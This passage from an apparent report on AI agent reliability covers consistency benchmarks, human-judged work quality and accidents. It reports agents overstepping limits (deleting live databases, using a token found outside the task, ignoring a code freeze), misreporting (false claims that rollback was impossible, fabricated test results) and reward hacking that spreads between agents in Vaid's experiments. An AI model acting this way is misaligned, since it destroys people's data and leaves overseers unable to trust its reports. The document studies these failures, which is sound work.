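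The separate metrics are better evidence. On GAIA, outcome consistency stayed flat from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. This is a fairly clean comparison because their accuracy scores, 33% and 63%, are both near the middle of the scale, where an agent has the most room to be inconsistent. Google's models did improve on GAIA, from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though accuracy also rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, which leaves less room for mixed results. So slow progress in consistency may be less of an industry-wide pattern than Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

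Small samples limit all of these results, especially on τ-bench. The paper specifies five runs of each task, but the tracker's figures for the 26 τ-bench tasks are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs per task, the outcome consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, a difference of one task. Even five runs per task are too few to measure high reliability well. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will pass all five runs on about 77% of tasks and look perfectly consistent on them.

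Two benchmarks also cover only a small part of what agents do, and the study used one scaffold for each. The scaffold can greatly affect the results. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that a missing piece of software had made agents fail every GAIA task that came with an Excel file. In the data, these failures look like a perfectly consistent weakness of the model. They also found that agents could get the answers from a file next to the question or from websites that host copies of the test. An agent that copies the answer every time will look both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked access to the answers and ran the tests again.

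Faulty answer keys can also distort the results. When an agent is right and the key is wrong, the agent's confidence lowers its predictability score. Princeton's *Provider: Google* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a predictability of 0.56 on the full set of airline tasks, including the 24 with errors, and 0.78 on the 26 verified tasks.

The safety scores are based on GPT-4o's assessments, and the researchers list as a limitation that it is older and weaker than many of the agents it assessed. They also warn that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

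### Would a good enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection to measuring reliability is that consistency isn't always wanted. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can ignore or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. This reply works well for metrics that compare an agent's steps between runs, but it is harder to think of a case where someone would want an agent to handle a refund correctly only some of the time.

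Inconsistency can still be useful, because when two runs of the same analysis disagree, the owner knows that something needs checking. Comparing runs won't reveal an error that the agent makes every time, such as leaving plate 7 out of the analysis.

The more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would automatically be reliable. This is trivially true at 100% accuracy, but Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks and will stay short of it as benchmarks get harder.

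If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency only when it is close to 100%, and the agents in the Princeton study were not that accurate.

Current models score close to the maximum on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. In one, the model had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them. In another, it had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answered without tools, so the study tested only the model inside an agent, not a whole agent.

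The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table shows results for six of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All 16 in a family |
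|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The results partly support the objection. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and less than half a point for GPT-6.2 Astra, so run-to-run inconsistency has almost disappeared in the most accurate model. However, models with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency. At low reasoning effort, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon both get about 91% right on a single attempt, but their pass^4 scores are 87.7% and 84.4%, respectively.

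Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, by the study's own count. GPT-6.2 Astra's few misses are almost all on questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues argue that the top models rarely lack the ability and mostly fail to use it consistently, because nearly every model can get at least one answer right in every family. But getting one version of a question right doesn't show that a model can do the other three.

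GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time. That figure would be 70% if its errors were random, but they cluster and so affect fewer runs, as with the steps of a long job. Different companies' models also often fail on the same question. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely missed the other three. Running an agent twice, or having another company's model check its answer, would often miss this kind of error.

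About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score on the strictest measure from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Refusals also counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% if those refusals had counted as correct.

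Everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a handful of earlier models had got wrong. The test also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual human testers, working without calculators, got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the single-attempt score of most of the 18 models on the full set. Each tester answered a question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get it right 16 times out of 16.

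## How good is the work agents deliver on real jobs?

Most of the tests described so far use an answer key or a program to mark the result. In paid work, a client or colleague usually looks at what the agent has handed in and decides whether to use it. Agents tend to do worse when people judge their work than when a program does, though how much worse depends on the job and on what the people have to decide.

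### Standing in for Epoch AI's staff

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried three times in 2026 to hand its own work to AI. In February, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave models some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. In a larger attempt in October, six models each received 11 tasks across five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new hire would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

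Epoch marked the results against a rubric listing what it expects from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Epoch ran another round of tests on six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two lead Epoch's index of general ability, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

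Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of the October tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% overstates how close a model came to success. Models may also earn their points on the easier items. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to learn a standard from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

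Some of Epoch's choices make the agents look worse. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 gets an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but it means the scores cover only tasks agents can't yet do. Epoch also gives agents one attempt with no feedback, which is harsher than what most employees face, since new hires routinely get comments on their first drafts. It is still the right condition for testing unattended work, where nobody is there to comment.

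### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and was worth $600.

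An agent does each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its files with those of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good. When the index launched, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives these figures for later models:

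| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The rate has risen about sixfold in eight months. Some of the increase may come from the better scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety used with the three newest models. The count of 38 projects also has a sampling error of nearly five percentage points either way. But Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5, so the best rate today is probably higher than 15.8%.

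Even so, an agent that fails five out of six projects is not reliable enough to leave alone with a client. Some failures might be excusable because the jobs are impossible as described, which may be true of some work inside AI companies. The freelance marketplace Upwork avoided this problem in its own test by using 322 jobs that human freelancers had already finished and clients had accepted, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent failed the job if it missed any critical criterion.

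This kind of rule is much stricter than Epoch's average. An agent that meets each critical criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 59% of jobs with five critical criteria and 12% of jobs with twenty. The drop would be smaller if the misses clustered in the same jobs, as an agent's errors tend to. But the share of jobs that meet every critical criterion can't exceed the average share of critical criteria met, so the same work can score 65% on the average and close to zero under the stricter rule.

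### Blind comparisons with experts

Agents do far better on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and take an expert seven hours on average. The agent must produce work such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled versions, one from the model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

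The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which rates models by Elo, the system used for chess players. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. In the standard Elo formula, a model that is D points ahead of another should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

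A ten-point Elo lead means an expected win rate of 51.4% in head-to-head comparisons, so the three models are practically level. Elo ratings depend only on how the models do against each other, and could stay the same even if every model's work became twice as good. An employer therefore can't use them to judge whether any of the models is good enough.

Experts prefer or accept a model's work 74% of the time in GDPval, while evaluators in another test accept only 16% of it. This is partly because the two groups see different things. GDPval's experts see only the task and the two versions, whereas a real client also knows what last year's report looked like and who is going to read this one. GDPval also asks for a comparison, so a flawed report wins if the other one is worse, and two reports can tie even though a client would send both back.

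This can't be the whole explanation, because the Remote Labor Index also compares agents with professionals. The difference in the jobs probably matters more. A project in the index takes on average more than three times as long as a GDPval task, and many produce an animation, a game or an architectural design. An agent has to watch or play work like that to check it. A spreadsheet is much closer to the text and code that language models handle best.

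Benchmarks for professional work also differ in how closely they reproduce working conditions. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Agents work among many irrelevant files, as an employee would, but about 90% of the tasks need only a text answer. The creators used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Epoch couldn't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

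An average across professions can also hide a weakness in one of them. GDPx, a benchmark that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis released in November, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, where the firm expects the best models to matter most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

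### Code that passes the tests

In software, researchers can check the same piece of work with both automatic tests and a human reviewer, which gives a much cleaner comparison than setting GDPval beside the Remote Labor Index. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code). In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, would read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

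METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on a review of 296 AI agent patches by four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests.

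Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and sometimes reject good code, so METR also had them judge patches written by people and scaled the agents' results accordingly. For example, if maintainers accepted only 80% of the human patches, an agent's 40% acceptance rate would be scaled up to 50%. Even after this adjustment, agents scored only about half as high as they did on the benchmark.

Some patches were rejected for code quality, which a maintainer might fix in five minutes. But The Decoder points out that many were rejected for the more basic reason that they didn't solve the underlying problem, even though they passed the tests. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the project's test tries only the year 2024. A patch that treats 2024 as a special case will pass, but the program will crash again in 2028.

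Four reviewers and three projects are a small sample, and the models were older than today's. METR also found signs that maintainers' ratings were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, though the evidence for this is weaker than for its main result. If it holds up, maintainers may still not merge most of the code, even though test scores have risen since then.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, has since tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a benchmark called FrontierCode, published in June (AI Beat, 2026). More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building tasks, and each task has a rubric by a maintainer of the project in question. The rubrics cover whether the patch works, whether it breaks anything else, and other qualities a reviewer would care about. AI Beat notes that a patch can pass its tests and still deserve rejection, for example because it is brittle,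 changes unrelated files, or comes with new tests that are too weak to catch the same bug if it returns.

By September 2026, AI was producing 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, according to internal figures reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

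The figure measures how people at one lab work with agents, not how often the agents fail. An engineer who gives an agent four instructions may have changed her mind or may like to work in small steps, and some of the 88.1% would probably have turned out fine with less attention. Even the "fully autonomous" category allows two rounds of instructions. Still, these engineers have some of the best models in the world and good reason to save time, and they mostly don't let the agent work unattended.

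### A whole working day

Besides producing individual patches or reports, an employee has to keep track of several duties as priorities change and follow the organisation's rules. ORGWorld tests whether agents can do this without constant direction in simulated nine-hour workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, consistent with 39 and 31 days out of 56. Of the other 16 models, 13 completed fewer than 20%.

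On GDPval-AA the top three models are almost impossible to tell apart, while on ORGWorld the first two are 14 points apart and most of the rest are far behind. The gaps on ORGWorld may be wider partly because one failed duty can spoil a whole day, as one failed step can spoil a long job.

Fable 5.2's result is impressive for a full day of unsupervised work, but an employer would need to consider longer periods. If its failures fell at random, it would get through five days in a row without failing only about 16% of the time. A real week could go worse, because a mistake on Monday can still cause problems on Thursday, and a simulation that restarts each day would miss those effects.

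### What a client notices and a test doesn't

An automatic test can check only what somebody thought to specify, and clients leave a lot out of their briefs because they assume a professional will know it. This is probably why agents have been better at making new things than at changing existing ones. When the Remote Labor Index launched, Scale AI found that agents were good at creating things from a simple prompt but bad at complex edits and precise briefs with many steps. Many different designs can satisfy a request for a new logo, but a client who asks for a wider door in an existing floor plan also expects every other wall to stay where it was, without having to say so.

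Evaluators attributed 45.6% of the failures at launch to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. A program could catch many of the file problems, for example by checking that every promised file exists and opens. Substandard work is harder to catch automatically. No simple check would have detected that Fable 5.1's chart for Epoch was too crowded, although Epoch's staff could see it at a glance.

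The most worrying defect in Epoch's October test was a wrong conclusion drawn from correct numbers. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, a cap on how much text each model could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing had crashed, but a colleague who knew the field would have asked straight away why a fifth of the answers were missing. As with plate 7, the agent had to decide whether an odd result came from the thing under study or from the experimental setup, but this time the agent had made the setup itself.

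Epoch could now add a rule that flags any experiment with more than, say, 5% blank answers. That would catch this mistake because someone has already seen it and can describe it. Rules may not catch the remaining mistakes as easily. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In Mollick's experience, those gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, written checks will catch a smaller share of the defects as models improve, and clients will depend more on a reviewer who knows the work.

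## What goes wrong when no one is checking?

An agent that fails a benchmark usually wastes only computing time, but one connected to a company's live systems can do damage before anybody has read its work. The people involved in two such accidents published enough detail to follow events step by step.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes shouldn't reach customers. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what happened next.

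The agent's login details didn't match what the system required. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of cloud storage) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Deleting the volume required an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete stored data. The agent sent one command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The volume's backups were also deleted, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

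When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the live system shared the volume. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive git commands unless the user asks. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule didn't strictly cover deleting storage, but a competent programmer would have seen that the same caution applied.

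Crane gives this reply too much weight by treating it as a written confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that asking an agent why it destroyed a database invites an apology. The commands the agent ran are better evidence, and they show that it searched for a key nobody had given it for this job.

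On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). PocketOS spent the weekend working as if the loss were permanent, but on Monday Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

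### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code and had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so it depended on the agent following the instruction. A small problem was again the trigger. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later wrote that it had panicked, but that statement is no better evidence of its reasoning than the PocketOS confession.

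The commands reached live data because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the finished product, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr accepts some blame for never considering that possibility.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. Both statements were false. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie, but it may have been a guess. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation. Either way, Lemkin could have believed the agent and stopped looking for a backup.

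### How a small obstacle becomes a deletion

A third, similar accident happened in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking the live system for the test one, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and this time the backups restored only part of the data.

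The PocketOS and Replit incidents show most clearly how this happens. The agent hits an obstacle and, instead of stopping to ask, improvises a fix outside its task. It has more access than the task requires, so the fix affects things it should never have touched. The system then runs the command immediately, with no easy way to undo it.

The improvised fix can be reasonable. Programmers often delete a broken test database and build a new one, which takes minutes and harms nobody. In all three accidents, test and live data weren't clearly separated, so an ordinary repair for a test system became a disaster.

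Removing any one of these causes would have prevented most of the harm. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, the agent would have received an error message. With separate databases for testing and production, Replit's agent would have wiped only test data. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program made the same request.

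The model and the people made different mistakes. At PocketOS, the model guessed when it could have checked, and it used a token meant for something else. At Replit, the model broke an instruction that a person could hardly have misunderstood. PocketOS and Railway share responsibility for the mistakes in the PocketOS set-up. PocketOS left the powerful token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

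Railway also had some warning about its delete command. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

Crane argues that PocketOS couldn't have prevented the problem by using a better model, because it was already using the best one on sale. That was a fair point in April, though a more careful model would presumably have stopped at the credential mismatch. But even a careful model will guess wrong in some small share of runs, whereas whoever sets up the system only has to remove a dangerous permission once. Removing it also guards against mistakes by tired employees.

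Watching the agent would probably not have helped. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 another agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person monitoring an agent can step in only if the action takes longer than they need to react.

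### Work that only looks finished

Some failures are harder to notice than a deleted database because the result looks fine. The Replit agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI.

The same model that does an agent's work also writes its closing message, which may not describe the work accurately. The agent can report that all tests passed when it never ran them. The biologist's agent could write that its ranking uses all twelve plates when it used only eleven, and she would have to open the code to find out.

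Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs, and reports success on those 90 and on five of the ten it failed. The owner receives 95 success reports, five of them false, and has no reason to check those five more closely than the rest. To trust the reports, the owner needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the scaffold's log of which tests ran and their results.

Even a genuine test result can mislead, because an agent can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The calendar patch that handles 2024 as a special case would be an example if the agent wrote it only to pass the test.

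### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on how agents pick up this behaviour from each other. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing each design and its predictions in writing beforehand. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, with an agent counted again for each round it worked.

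Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. A typical cheat was to write code that detected the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer.

In the team experiments, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that accounted for about 80% of the agents:

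| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record showing only honest work | 4% |
| Record showing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record showing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 33% came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. With an empty team record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A company could easily put the same sentence in an agent's instructions without meaning to permit cheating.

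Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat the "accepted" label as permission, or because they see in the record a method that gets past the test. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But most agents still copied the cheat with that line added, and a third did so after seeing the reviewer's verdict, which suggests that seeing working code is often enough to prompt copying.

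A warning from an honest agent helped prevent cheating if it came early. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents followed its example. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of twelve networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

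It is less clear whether the habit carries over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with a cheat in view. Vaid cautions that this ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The 94% doesn't predict how often agents cheat in an ordinary office, because all the tasks were programming problems that no honest solution could pass and Vaid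 planted the first cheat in most experiments.

Groups of agents have also targeted the grading outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Why accident reports give no failure rate

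Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such harm. The larger problem is that nobody has counted the runs that caused no harm, so the rate is unknown. It would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million runs, and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. A rising number of accidents also doesn't show that agents are getting worse. If accidents triple while use grows tenfold, the risk per run falls by 70%.

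A company's own clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each run had a 1% risk of an accident, 300 runs in a row would go smoothly only about 5% of the time, so a company with that record can be fairly confident that its risk is lower. But it can't rule out a 0.5% risk, which would produce the same record 22% of the time. If the accident is a wiped database that costs $100,000, a 0.5% risk means an expected loss of $500 per run.

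Reports can also be wrong about what happened. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident register, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's account, in which unnamed sources blame an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true if a person gave an agent permission to delete the files.

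Accident registers are also heavily biased towards damage that somebody notices. A missing database stops a business within minutes. If the biologist's agent wrongly drops plate 7 and writes a tidy report, nobody will record the mistake unless somebody repeats the analysis.

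## Can agents improve an analysis when there is no score to aim at?

One way to catch mistakes like the one about plate 7 is to give agents an analysis that experts have already done. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a study of how fruit flies walk. It compares the agents' work with the scientists' at every stage, from raw video to the final statistical test. At some stages the agent had a score to improve, but at others it had to judge for itself whether its latest version was better than the one before.

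### Seven stages from video to result

The fly experiment tests whether particular neurons affect walking. It uses optogenetics, a technique that changes the activity of chosen neurons with light. The data cover ten strains of fly, each with a different small set of affected neurons, plus a control strain. Each of the 44 videos shows about ten flies in a round arena at 150 frames per second, and the light comes on ten times per video. The final result is whether the light changes how long a fly's foot stays on the ground during a step.

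Getting there takes seven stages:

| Stage | What the code must do | Expert effort to build it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Find every fly in every frame and keep track of which is which | Days to months | At least as accurate as an established fly tracker |
| Registration | Find the edge of the arena, convert pixels to millimetres and clean up gaps | Hours to days | Very close to the scientists' values, e.g. arena centre within 5 pixels |
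| Keypoint tracking | Train a model to locate 21 points on each fly, such as the leg tips | Days to months | Error at most 1.5 times that of the scientists' tool |
| Feature computation | Turn the tracks into 16 measures, such as speed and turning | Hours to days | For most measures, average error within 1% of the normal spread |
| Walking classification | Train a model to label each frame as walking or not | Days to months | At least 95% of the accuracy of the scientists' classifier |
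| Gait segmentation | Decide when each leg is on the ground and when it is in the air | Days | Agrees with the scientists' algorithm at least 95% as well as that algorithm agrees with hand labels |
| Statistical comparison | Test each strain against the controls at two walking speeds | Hours | All 60 yes-or-no results correct, with some leeway for borderline cases |

Scientists building a body tracker draw the tracked positions over the video and look for flies the program missed or swapped. They also invent measures for particular kinds of mistake. For the keypoint and walking models, they can compare the output with hand-made labels.

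The agents usually got three videos to develop their code on, and the researchers then ran the code on all 44. For stages graded video by video, a full pass required success on at least 95% of the videos. The study tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and both models in a third scaffold called Terminus-2. Each of these four set-ups attempted each stage three times, with up to six hours per attempt.

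### Results by stage

Claude Code and Codex also attempted the whole pipeline in a single run, three times each, with full instructions for every stage. The table shows the number of full passes.

| Stage | Alone, all four set-ups | Alone, Claude Code and Codex only | Within the whole pipeline, Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Registration | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
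| Keypoint tracking | 9 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Feature computation | 10 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6, given correct body tracking |
| Walking classification | 11 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gait segmentation | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6, given correct body tracking |
| Statistical comparison | 8 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Agents mostly solved feature computation and walking classification, and several of their keypoint and walking models matched or beat the scientists' own. These stages are substantial, averaging about 450 lines of code each.

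No set-up came close to passing the body-tracking task. The best scored 0.044 on a scale where 1 matches the scientists' tracker, so it made more than 20 times as many errors as the tracker did. No set-up passed even with the required accuracy lowered by five percentage points. The scores under the two pass marks suggest that the scientists' tracker makes very roughly two errors per 100 fly positions, and the best agents around 40.

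The other verdicts depend more on the tolerance. If the researchers allow twice the deviation in gait segmentation, 8 of 12 runs pass instead of 2, which means many of the failed runs were close to passing. If they allow half the deviation in feature computation, the number of passing runs falls from 10 to 0.

The expert standard also contained mistakes. When agents kept failing registration on certain videos, the researchers found that the reference had flipped coordinates. They also found a bug in the reference code for handling angles, and errors in the scientists' feature definitions that several rounds of peer review had missed.

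### Why no complete run passed

In another six runs, the researchers gave Claude Code and Codex only the raw data and the scientific goal, and left them to work out the stages. None of the 12 complete runs produced a passing final comparison. Across those 12 runs, the agents had 48 chances to detect a strain with a real effect, and they detected one. Having 48 chances in 12 runs implies that four of the ten strains had an effect, so an agent that reported "no effect" every time would have got six strains right, more than either set-up averaged.

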